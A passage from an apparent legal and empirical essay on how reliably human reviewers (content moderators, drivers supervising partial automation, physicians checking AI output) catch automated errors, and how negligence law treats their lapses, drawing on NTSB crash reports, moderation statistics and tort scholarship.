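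More moderators would probably be needed at any given pace, because the simulation assumes that they recognise every hateful tweet they read. If they caught 80% of them, the same staff would prevent about 64% of exposure. People also tend to miss things that are rare, and hateful tweets would be rare even in this queue. The 21,665 moderators would read about 5.8 million tweets a day, but people posted only about 225,000 hateful ones, so at least 96% of what the moderators read would not be hateful.

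Most of the hateful tweets that stayed up are therefore poor evidence that moderators were careless. There were too few moderators to have read most of those tweets, and Twitter decided how many to employ.

### What the platforms' error figures measure

Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies publish very different figures on moderation errors. Meta estimated in December 2025 that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts decisions that platforms reversed after users complained to them. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that users and organisations took to an independent body between April 2025 and March 2026.

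| Measure | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's removals that were mistaken | About 10% | All removals in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Decisions that platforms reversed on appeal | 30% | 165 million appealed decisions |
| Decisions that Appeals Centre Europe overturned after seeing the content | 59% | 2,907 disputes |
| The same, including default decisions | 88% | 10,285 disputes |

In a default decision, the user won automatically because the platform didn't supply the content. The 88% figure therefore mostly measures how often platforms failed to cooperate. The 59% figure comes from people who cared enough to pursue a dispute. It combines 52% for posts that platforms had removed with 63% for posts they had left up.

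By mid-2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These are the most useful of the available figures because they cover all removals, whether or not anyone complained. Meta also points out that mistaken removals were less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but that is a poor measure of the quality of its decisions because almost all posts are harmless and would never be considered for removal.

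None of these figures is a catch rate. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 1,000 posts and users appeal 200 of those removals. Users also appeal 100 removals of posts that did break the rules. Moderators restore 150 of the wrongly removed posts and 10 of the others. The reversal rate is 53% (160 of 300), and the catch rate is 75% (150 of the 200 errors the moderators saw), but the appeals process corrected only 15% of all the errors.

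If another 700 people with bad posts appeal and moderators restore a tenth of those posts too, the reversal rate falls to 23%, even though the moderators are as good at spotting errors as before. A high reversal rate can mean that the first decisions were poor, that only people with strong cases appealed, or that the platform is lenient on appeal. Appeals also come after the harm, so a successful appeal doesn't show that anyone caught the error in time.

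Meta's one-in-ten figure isn't enough to calculate a catch rate either. It measures the errors that remain after any human review, and the calculation also needs the number of wrong flags before moderators saw them. The DSA reports do give figures for the automated systems alone, including precision (the share of their detections that are correct) and recall (the share of violating posts they find). Trujillo and colleagues write that Facebook reported 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% recall for its systems. Because violations are so rare, a system can miss nearly half of them and still have almost perfect accuracy.

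Other entries are hard to believe. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content, which would mean that its systems missed nearly everything. TikTok reported an accuracy of 91.8%, down from 99.2% for the previous six months (TikTok, 2025). The EU introduced a standard reporting template between the two reports, so the drop may reflect a change in method more than a change in moderation.

Readers often can't tell from the reports which decisions a person made. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but marked none of their individual decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation but also reported making them on the day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

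There is very little direct evidence about how often professional moderators reject an AI's wrong flags. The Reddit studies measured agreement among volunteers, the DSA experiment tested ordinary users, and the platforms' figures combine human and machine errors. Platforms could fill this gap fairly cheaply by adding flagged posts that specialists had already cleared to moderators' queues and publishing the share that moderators wrongly removed. Until they do, courts will have no good figure for how many wrong flags a competent moderator would catch.

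A moderator would need the error rate for each language, not just an average, because classifiers are much worse in some languages than in others. According to leaked Meta documents, now several years old and cited by the digital rights group EFF, the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. A moderator who knew that figure, rather than only the company's overall average, would have had good reason to doubt any such flag on an Arabic post.

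### Why moderators are rarely sued

Someone whose post is removed usually doesn't know who reviewed it, or whether anyone did. The moderator often works for a contractor and has little money. After a wrongful removal, the person who posted usually loses an audience or some income, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. If a moderator leaves a threat up and someone carries it out, the victim has suffered a kind of harm that negligence law covers, but would struggle to show that the moderator owed a duty of care to a stranger. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act blocks most claims over other people's posts and protects removals made in good faith.

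European law puts the obligations on the company. According to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, the DSA sets no staffing levels, but it requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently and have qualified staff for complaints. Regulators can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Vargas Penagos cites an argument by Griffin and Stallman that this makes it unnecessary to add a human to the process merely so that someone is accountable. A platform has less to gain from blaming a moderator if it is responsible for the decision anyway.

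### Care under a quota

Although moderators rarely end up in court, their work shows how the Learned Hand test changes when a reviewer can't choose how much time to spend. Suppose a moderator has an hour for 100 flagged posts, ten of which the classifier flagged wrongly. In this example, which uses invented catch rates, a 36-second look catches 60% of the wrong flags and a 72-second look catches 80%.

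If she takes the quick look at every post, she catches six of the ten errors. If she takes twice as long, she gets through only 50 posts, which contain about five errors, and catches four. The quick look catches more errors, so she isn't negligent for failing to give each post more time. The platform, however, could pay for a second hour, at the $20 that Tonneau and colleagues assume for English-language moderators, and catch eight errors instead of six. Each extra error caught would cost $10, which is worth paying if a wrongful removal does more than $10 of harm. The platform's fault for the quota, if any, would lie in how it designed the review.

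A moderator with a quota can still choose where to spend her time. Obvious spam may need five seconds, which leaves more for a post that might be a real threat or a news report about one. Passing a difficult post to a specialist takes hardly any time, so if she can do that, she would have little excuse for guessing when the stakes were high. A quota also wouldn't excuse her for approving a removal without opening the post, unless it left her no time to open it.

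## How reliably do drivers supervise partly automated cars?

The driver of a partly automated car may have five seconds to notice a hazard, realise that the car isn't going to react, and brake or steer, while a moderator working to a quota may have 36 seconds for each post. The car steers and controls its speed under the driver's supervision, which the standards body SAE International classes as Level 2 automation.

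Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on certain mapped highways, while a camera on the steering column tracks their eyes. In the owner's manual, Ford tells drivers they are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road "at all times", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

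The manual is less clear about what the system will miss. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in Ford's Mustang Mach-E doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design because sensors easily mistake distant signs and bridges for stopped cars, and needless braking endangers the traffic behind. A separate emergency braking system can respond to stationary vehicles, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems to do so at high speed in the dark. The manual warns that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but doesn't mention the 65 mph limit. A driver who has often felt the car slow down behind braking traffic could reasonably expect it to stop for a broken-down car too.

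Supervising a car is also very different from reading a scan. A radiologist who is unsure can look again or ask a colleague, but a driver at 75 mph travels 110 feet every second. Radiologists train for years, whereas drivers don't have to pass any test on the automation. Swain and Guttmann expected people to miss very little when their own lives are at stake, as drivers' are. But their estimate was for checking something before working on it, and a driver has to keep checking for hours while almost nothing goes wrong.

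### Do drivers keep watching?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, ran two month-long studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a system that requires hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024).

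In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) analysed drivers in three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the research. Drivers in the first two groups, of ten each, were more likely to be distracted or to take both hands off the wheel in the second fortnight than in the first. The nine drivers in the third group were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month.

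The third group's result is discouraging because that group had the newest attention reminders. But the researchers recruited only frequent highway drivers for it, so they couldn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the drivers. The 30% figure also doesn't measure how often drivers miss hazards, since a driver who is eating may still see a stopped car.

In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot after about 90 minutes of training (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the wheel. If it detected no force, it showed a reminder, followed by louder and more urgent alerts. As a last resort, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

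Over a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. For about half of these, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated. Of those, 16 ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

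Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers also began to look away from the road more during the warnings and in the ten seconds before and after them, and to take their hands off the wheel again sooner. A manufacturer that counted only escalations would have wrongly concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned how long they could do something else before the system's response became unpleasant.

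Other researchers have found that drivers are not always less attentive with automation. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 30 people with no experience of automation each used one of five cars for six to eight weeks. Before and after this period, the researchers tested the drivers' responses to a separate signal to measure how much of their attention driving took up. At first, the drivers seemed to pay more attention to driving with the automation on than with it off. By the end, their attention while using the automation had fallen, at least on the easier roads.

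The first result may show that supervising an unfamiliar system takes effort, which doesn't necessarily mean that drivers are good at spotting its errors. But it counts against the idea that people stop paying attention as soon as a car can steer itself. A new user may supervise fairly carefully at first, then gradually relax because nothing goes wrong.

The same drivers drove without automation one day a week. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, compared those days with the others and found no significant increase in fatigue or fidgeting when the automation was on. Listening to the radio was the only distraction that increased. Drivers did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks passed, but this may be because they were getting used to the car.

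The choice of comparison may explain part of the difference from the Volvo study. People tend to turn automation on when the road is easy, as Cooper's drivers did, and that is probably also when they reach for their phones. Comparing automated driving with the driving people chose to do themselves can therefore make automation look more distracting than it is. Cooper's study reduced this problem by including a weekly day without automation. But with only 30 drivers, it could easily have missed a real effect, and its drivers did trigger more warnings as they gained experience. The evidence that supervision becomes more relaxed with practice is therefore stronger than the evidence that automation itself causes distraction.

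A larger study may help to settle this. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan to analyse more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, including their crashes and near crashes. The researchers will also examine whether people turn automation on because they want to do something distracting or are getting sleepy. That matters for negligence because a driver who turns on the system to text has made a deliberate choice, while one whose attention drifts may not notice.

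### The San Antonio crash

On the night of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was following directions to a charging station in San Antonio, driving a Ford Mach-E with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane. The NTSB couldn't establish why, although the Honda's driver was probably at nearly four times the legal alcohol limit. The Ford hit the Honda at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone, killing its driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its systems had braked or steered to avoid the crash.

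The road was straight and lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear line of sight for about 12 seconds. Police found no sign that he was intoxicated. Over the last five seconds, he looked at the car's central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

BlueCruise gave no warning during those five seconds. Its monitoring system warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds could reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look at the road only 4% of the time and never get a warning. The system recorded this driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

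He had received two earlier warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning, the Honda was less than 900 feet ahead and in his line of sight. He must have looked up briefly, because the warning stopped, but he then returned to the screen. Like the Tesla drivers, he did what the system required without really going back to driving.

A stopped car is hard to spot at night in short glances, because it looks much like a moving one until its image starts to grow, and because drivers don't expect one on a nearly empty highway. The NTSB cites a 2022 experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched very short clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious.

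Drivers who look away for longer also react more slowly when they look back. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB also cites, drivers took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds. A car going 75 mph travels 55 feet in that extra half-second.

Another driver had avoided the same Honda 5 to 15 seconds earlier. She was driving a Chevrolet without cruise control at about the same speed, and changed lanes quickly when she saw the Honda. She described this as a narrow escape and didn't remember any lights on the Honda, although the NTSB found that some were probably on. So the hazard was hard to see, but an attentive driver could avoid it.

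The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which resulted from relying too much on the automation. It listed the Honda's position in the road and the car's inability to detect the Honda as contributing factors.

### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode killed two men on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Prius had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped his Hyundai Elantra behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

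The NTSB estimated that the 23-year-old driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14% and 0.19%, compared with Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08%. Tests also found cannabis. The car's monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but its camera had photographed her holding what appeared to be a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators tested a matching car with a man sitting in the same position. Whenever he looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

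Her speed also gave her less time to react. The curve and slope of the road allowed a clear view of the Elantra for about five seconds at 71 mph, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have blocked the view for some of that time. Its driver swerved around the stopped cars, then lost control and hit the barriers. BlueCruise had stored data for only the last two seconds before the Ford's crash, so the NTSB couldn't tell when the Genesis had moved out of the way. The NTSB still thought an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to start avoiding the Elantra.

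The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's impairment and to her distraction, which it said came from relying too much on the automation and misusing it. It listed her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

NBC Philadelphia reported that the authorities charged her with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, involuntary manslaughter, tampering with evidence and several other offences. Arizona had already brought a similar prosecution against the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Her lawyer pointed out that Pennsylvania law requires proof that the intoxication caused the deaths, according to the Associated Press' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E* (2024).

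That requirement could matter a good deal in a case like this. If the Genesis had moved aside only two seconds before the crash, a sober driver at the same speed might have hit the Elantra too. In a civil case, the victims' families wouldn't need to separate the effects of the alcohol, the phone and the speed, because the driver was responsible for all three. They would only need to show that she would probably have avoided the crash, or made it survivable, by driving with reasonable care.

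### Overreliance and misconduct

The NTSB found overreliance in both crashes, but the two drivers behaved very differently. A useful test is whether the same behaviour would have been careless in a car with no automation. The Philadelphia driver's plainly would have been, because she was drunk and driving 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Automation may have made it easier for her to use her phone, but the case against her doesn't depend on how well people can supervise machines.

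The San Antonio driver is a closer case. Each of his last three looks at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the maximum in federal guidelines for designing in-car devices, and sober drivers often check directions. But the two earlier warnings mean he had twice looked away for at least five seconds, and in five seconds the car covered nearly 550 feet. That would be careless in any car, though in an ordinary car he probably wouldn't have done it, because he would have drifted out of his lane. He could easily have looked up or waited to check the directions. Overreliance explains why he took the risk, but it doesn't make the risk reasonable, especially after two warnings.

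The drivers who avoided the stopped cars help to show what reasonable care could achieve, but there were only a few of them, and the Chevrolet's driver was controlling her car herself, so her success may not show what a driver supervising automation could do. The same problem arises with the radiologists in Taib's experiment, who found far more of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it. Judging drivers by what they could do unaided is easier to justify, because a driver can switch the automation off whenever she likes, while a radiologist may have no say in whether the AI's marks appear on her screen.

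It would be harder to judge a sober driver who kept her eyes on the road but whose mind wandered after an uneventful hour. The NTSB distinguishes this unintentional disengagement from deliberate misuse, such as texting or watching videos. Liability might deter misuse because it is a choice, but a wandering mind is closer to the vigilance decrement, and the most a driver can do about it may be to take breaks or drive manually for a while.

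A court would also struggle to tell an attentive driver from one who was thinking about something else. BlueCruise's monitoring system recorded both Ford drivers as attentive just before they crashed, so such a record is weak evidence of care. A record of ignored warnings is stronger evidence of carelessness, although the Tesla study shows that some systems also warn people who have a hand on the wheel.

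Better monitoring could catch more of this behaviour. Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, requires top-rated cars to warn drivers who look away for three seconds, or whose shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so such a system would probably have warned him sooner. But cameras can't detect whether a driver looking at a stopped car has understood that it isn't moving.

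### What crash reports leave out

These investigations explain two failures in detail, but they don't show how often drivers step in successfully, because there is usually no crash to report when a driver brakes in time. At best, crash reports give the number of failures that drivers missed, which isn't enough to calculate the share they caught.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. These reports don't show how reliably drivers catch the car's errors, because they don't count the errors drivers corrected in time. If all 35 crashes involved a driver failing to correct an error by the car, the catch rate would be 74% if drivers had corrected another 100 errors, and 99.97% if they had corrected another 100,000.

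Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. If a company can take that long to learn about a fatal crash, it may never learn about some less serious ones.

The reports also contain little information about what the driver was doing. Manufacturers must report a qualifying crash if partial automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so some reports may involve drivers who had already taken over. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's data show that its driver assistance was engaged, but the published data are partly redacted, and engagement alone doesn't show whether the driver was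 watching the road or tried to steer back.

Calculating a crash rate requires knowing how many miles drivers travel with automation on. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report those miles, but NHTSA didn't, and in 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action". A crash rate would still need careful interpretation, because drivers use automation more on easy roads. A low rate might be due to safe highways or a car that rarely makes mistakes, rather than to drivers being good at catching those mistakes.

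Counting takeovers has the opposite problem. A driver who brakes early for a stopped car has taken over, but her own car might have stopped by itself a second later. Many of a cautious driver's takeovers will be unnecessary, like a reviewer's rejections of good outputs. To count only the failures she corrected, a manufacturer would have to work out what the car would have done without her, perhaps by replaying its sensor data in a simulation.

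Planted errors are much harder to use with drivers than in a hospital or a content moderation queue, because researchers can't leave stopped cars on a highway to test whether drivers brake. They can stage failures in simulators or on test tracks, but drivers there know they are being tested. To learn how people supervise a car they have come to trust, researchers would also need to test them after weeks of ordinary use, since drivers may be most attentive when the system is new to them.

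## Is a lapse negligent if every careful reviewer sometimes lapses?

A lapse is an unintended slip of attention or execution by someone who is trying to take care. Courts usually treat a lapse that injures somebody as negligent, however rare it was, even though they compare people with a reasonable person and reasonable people have lapses too. No driver, radiologist or moderator catches every error they could have caught.

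Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs a year, of which 2% are wrong. Each of the 200 wrong outputs has a plain fault on the screen, like the blood thinner in the naproxen case, so none of the errors is impossible to see. As before, a careful check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, and a glance costs $1 and catches 40%, but each missed error now causes a loss of only $2,000. The reviewer checks everything carefully, catches 160 errors and misses 40.

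Each of the 40 misses looks negligent on its own. The fault was in the output she reviewed, and another careful look at it would have cost $10 and prevented a $2,000 loss.

Her practice as a whole looks reasonable. Careful checking costs $90,000 a year more than glancing and prevents $160,000 of harm, so she owes it under the Learned Hand test. A second careful check of the 9,840 outputs she approved would cost $98,400 and prevent at most $80,000 of harm, so she doesn't owe that. (Suppose a second glance would find fewer than five of the 40 errors, because she has already decided that these outputs are fine. It wouldn't be worth its cost either.)

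### Precautions that people must repeat

Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, explains the puzzle by separating how often someone ought to take a precaution from how often they manage to. An airline can weigh costs and benefits to decide how many times an inspector should check a cargo door. If the answer is once before every take-off, the inspector has to remember every time, and even a reasonable inspector may forget once or twice over a career. Perfect consistency takes more effort than the separate checks added together, and beyond some point greater consistency isn't worth the effort. Grady compares this to tennis, where a champion who never made an unforced error would have to play too timidly to win.

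He calls an inadvertent miss a "compliance error". These errors are very common in driving. He quotes an estimate, which goes back to a 1962 book, that a driver makes an error every two miles and has a collision every 61,000 miles, or about 30,000 errors for each collision.

Courts seldom excuse a lapse that causes harm. In Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co. (1931), an employee had to brake each roller coaster car before a curve. He failed to brake one, for unexplained reasons, and it left the track. The court called a failure to brake "clear negligence itself". In Mackey v. Allen (1965), a pharmacist forgot to lock a basement door after a delivery. A woman looking for a clinic opened it by mistake and fell down the steps, and the court held him liable. Nobody in the case raised the fact that he had been busy filling prescriptions.

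Grady thinks courts do this because avoidable and unavoidable slips look alike. A driver who hits a pedestrian can always say that she had been watching carefully until that moment, and the pedestrian can't disprove it. To excuse only careful people, a court would have to examine the defendant's character and hear from her friends and colleagues, so it is easier to hold everyone liable for every slip.

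The result is what Grady calls a pocket of strict liability, or liability without fault, inside the law of negligence. If courts held the reviewer in the example liable for all 40 misses, she or her employer would pay $80,000 a year, or $8 for every output she checked. More care wouldn't be worth its cost, so the $80,000 would be an expense of doing the work. Drivers accept a similar expense when they buy insurance.

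Courts do excuse some slips that are easy to distinguish from ordinary carelessness. A driver who crashes because he sneezes or faints without warning is usually not liable, and courts give more latitude to someone facing a sudden emergency that he didn't cause. A physician who missed the blood thinner because a patient collapsed beside her would have a fair excuse. Sixty uneventful approvals in a row wouldn't count as an emergency, although they may affect her attention just as much.

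### Juries that forgive

American juries are more forgiving than this suggests. In 1994 Grady wrote that a surgeon who forgot to count the sponges couldn't tell the jury it was an innocent mistake, and cited an Alabama case. Alabama's highest court changed course in 2004, holding that a jury could clear a surgeon who had left something inside a patient. Grady's 2019 article collects many similar decisions, in which appeal courts let juries forgive surgeons, pharmacists who dispensed the wrong drug, and drivers who ran into the car in front.

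In Minnegren v. Nozar, a 2016 California case, two independent witnesses testified that the defendant had driven through a stop sign and accelerated into the junction, where he hit the plaintiff's car. He said that he had stopped, but also that he was "only human" and had "made a mistake". The jury found for him. The appeal court upheld the verdict on the ground that not every mistake is negligence, and the plaintiff had to pay the defendant's court costs.

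California judges can now tell juries in medical cases that a practitioner isn't necessarily negligent for an error that was reasonable in the circumstances. A physician who approved a wrong AI recommendation could ask for the same instruction.

Forgiveness of this kind helps some careful reviewers, but it's unpredictable. If juries forgave half of the 40 misses, 20 patients would receive $2,000 each and 20 others with the same injury would receive nothing. The forgiven reviewers might not be the careful ones, since jurors may like one defendant more than another. In most other common-law countries, judges decide negligence cases without a jury. They have to give reasons, which probably makes it harder to forgive a plain error out of sympathy.

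### When the accident is evidence of negligence

Under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer negligence from an accident even if the injured person can't say exactly what the defendant did wrong. The name comes from Byrne v. Boadle (1863), in which a barrel fell on a man outside a shop and knocked him out. He couldn't say what the workers had failed to do, but the court let his case go to the jury.

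Under the usual American version of res ipsa loquitur, the accident must be of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen without negligence, the defendant must have had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and the injured person must not have contributed to it. The jury may reject the inference of negligence, and the defendant can offer evidence against it.

Grady argues that the inference is strongest where slips cause a large share of accidents:

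share of accidents caused by slips = accidents from slips ÷ (accidents from slips + unavoidable accidents)

His best examples are two disappearances in good weather. One court let a jury infer negligence when a commercial aircraft vanished on its way from Alaska to Seattle, but another court refused to when a crab boat sank. The boat had little safety equipment, so it could have been lost in many ways without anyone being careless. The aircraft had a great deal of safety equipment, all of which people had to remember to inspect and watch.

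Better technology can therefore produce both fewer accidents and stronger negligence claims. Suppose an airline without radar has ten crashes, seven of them unavoidable and three caused by slips. Radar prevents six of the unavoidable crashes, but one pilot fails to look at the screen and crashes. The total falls from ten to five, while the share caused by slips rises from 30% to 80%.

Adding a human reviewer to an AI system has the same effect. Without review, the system in the example injures 200 people a year, perhaps without anyone being negligent. Review reduces that number to 40, but each of those 40 people can point to a check that the reviewer missed.

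The inference should be much weaker when errors are hard to see. Suppose reviewers do 90% of their checks carefully and rush the other 10%:

| Type of error | Careful checks catch | Rushed checks catch | Misses per 1,000 errors, careful / rushed | Share of misses from rushed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 95% | 40% | 45 / 60 | 57% |
| Subtle | 30% | 10% | 630 / 90 | 12.5% |

A reviewer who misses an obvious error probably rushed. If a court also treats slips during careful checks as negligent, it can be even more confident that the reviewer was negligent, because nearly every miss of an obvious error then counts as negligence. Most subtle errors that get through are missed by careful reviewers who did nothing wrong, so missing one is poor evidence of negligence.

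The requirement of exclusive control is another obstacle. A reviewer usually controls neither the AI nor the time and tools she has for checking its output, so a court may refuse to draw the inference against her alone.

### A defence for people who prepare properly

Cooter and Porat (2014) argue in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* that courts should excuse some lapses. They describe a motorist driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles without cruise control, where the speed limit is 70 mph. He aims for 65, but his speed varies, and he has an accident at 73. He could not choose his exact speed at every moment, but he could choose to sleep well the night before, take breaks, check the speedometer and aim for a speed below the limit.

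Cooter and Porat call driving at a safe speed a first-order precaution, because it directly affects the chance of an accident. Sleep, breaks and checking the speedometer are second-order precautions, which make lapses less likely or less serious. For a reviewer, reading the medication list is a first-order precaution. Second-order precautions include resting, training, pacing the work and using a screen that makes drug conflicts easy to see.

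They propose a defence for someone who lapses despite reasonable second-order precautions. Let x₁ be the care that someone takes at the moment of the accident and x₂ the care she takes to prevent lapses, with x₁\* and x₂\* as the legal standards. The usual rule and the proposed one are:

- usual rule: liable if x₁ < x₁\*
- with the defence: liable if x₁ < x₁\*, unless the defendant proves that x₂ ≥ x₂\*

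In the early twentieth century, someone injured by a defective bottle bore the burden of proving that the manufacturer's quality control was poor, and rarely had the evidence. Manufacturers could therefore neglect quality control and escape liability. Under Cooter and Porat's rule, defendants gain by taking proper second-order precautions and recording them, provided that keeping the record doesn't cost too much.

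Courts already accept a similar defence sometimes. In Plowman v. Digatono (1995), a Minnesota policeman looked away from the traffic to hang up his radio microphone and hit the car in front. A jury found that he wasn't negligent, and the appeal court agreed that jurors could excuse his momentary lapse.

Cooter and Porat also find that courts are more lenient about doctors' judgments than about how doctors carry them out. In the California case Powell v. Kleinman (2007), doctors failed to diagnose a spinal injury promptly. The court ruled out liability for their initial decision not to test for weakness, but held that they could be negligent for later deciding on an MRI scan and never carrying it out. By the same reasoning, a physician who noticed the blood thinner and decided that a short course of naproxen was worth the risk would be less likely to be found negligent than one who never noticed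 it, even if the decision was wrong.

### How liability for lapses can distort choices

If people pay for the harm their lapses cause but not for other accidents, they have a reason to choose methods with fewer lapses, even when those methods do more harm. Cooter and Porat give an invented example about childbirth. Vaginal delivery harms 1% of mothers, and a doctor's lapse causes three quarters of those injuries. Caesarean delivery harms 2%, and a lapse causes one quarter. The caesarean is twice as dangerous, but the doctor is liable in 0.5% of cases instead of 0.75%.

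A deployer choosing between a human reviewer and an automated check could face the same temptation. Suppose the automated check costs slightly more than the reviewer and misses 50 errors a year instead of 40, but a court would find the deployer careful for using it because no better automated check exists at a sensible price.

| | Cost of checking | Harm from missed errors | Total | Deployer pays under the usual rule | Deployer pays with the defence |
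|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | $100,000 | $80,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| Automated check | $110,000 | $100,000 | $210,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |

Under the usual rule, the deployer saves $70,000 by choosing the automated check, although that choice is worse overall. With the defence, the human reviewer becomes the cheaper choice. This argument assumes the human reviewer is better, which isn't always true. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the automated check stopped far more of them than people did, so a rule that discouraged human review would have done some good there.

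### One act or the whole pattern

Fennell, in *Accidents and Aggregates*, traces the distortion to how much behaviour a court looks at. Suppose a surgeon leaves a sponge in one patient in a million, and a sponge-counting machine makes the same mistake equally often. A court will probably compare "apples to orchards", as Fennell puts it, by looking only at the surgeon's single mistake but at the machine's overall error rate. A moment's extra care would always have been worth it to avoid the single mistake, whereas for the machine the court will probably ask whether a better one would have been worth the money.

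The surgeon didn't know which moment would be crucial, so to be sure of avoiding the mistake, she would have needed perfect attention through a million operations. Similarly, nobody knew when the machine was about to fail, so someone would have had to pay an assistant to watch it all the time. This similarity weakens one reason people may give for treating the two cases differently, which is that the surgeon could have tried harder at the crucial moment.

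When a reviewer misses an AI system's error and a patient is injured, a court may judge the developer on the system's overall record but the reviewer on that one error. The developer can say that its system is right 98% of the time and that nobody could have made it much better. The reviewer caught 80% of the remaining errors, but the patient's lawyer will ask her only about the one she missed. She would seem to be the careless party even if both had done as well as anyone reasonably could.

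Courts could remove the mismatch by judging the reviewer on her whole pattern of work, as Cooter and Porat's defence would partly do. Fennell prefers instead to hold users of automated processes strictly liable for each failure, while people stay liable for their lapses. Under this rule, the deployer in the table above would pay $180,000 with the human reviewer and $210,000 with the automated check, so it would choose the reviewer. The rule would also spare courts from working out how careful a person usually is.

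### What a reviewer's record can show

Cooter and Porat's defence is useful only if courts can see how people behave when nothing goes wrong. Fennell points out that this is getting easier even for drivers. Some car insurers already give discounts to customers who let a smartphone record their speeding and hard braking, and a driver could use the same data in court to show that she is usually careful.

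AI review should be easier still, because the work happens on a computer. A deployer can log how long the reviewer worked without a break, how many outputs she handled per hour, whether she opened the relevant documents and how often she objected. Working hours and breaks are good evidence of second-order precautions. Time per item is much weaker evidence of attention, as the experiment with greenhouse gas figures showed.

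Planted errors are better evidence, because they show what a reviewer noticed. Suppose a competent reviewer catches 80% of obvious errors and a careless one catches 60%. If the deployer plants 20 errors, the careless reviewer has about a one in 20 chance of catching 16 or more and passing for a competent one. With 200 planted errors, she has almost no chance of reaching 80%. The planted errors need to resemble real ones. They also need to be rare, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

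Planted errors could also address one of the courts' worries about evidence of past mistakes. Grady reports that American courts generally don't let jurors deciding whether a defendant was negligent hear about his earlier errors. The worry is that two wrongly filled prescriptions could ruin a pharmacist whose overall record was better than most. A test with planted errors counts catches as well as misses, so it gives a fairer picture of the reviewer's record.

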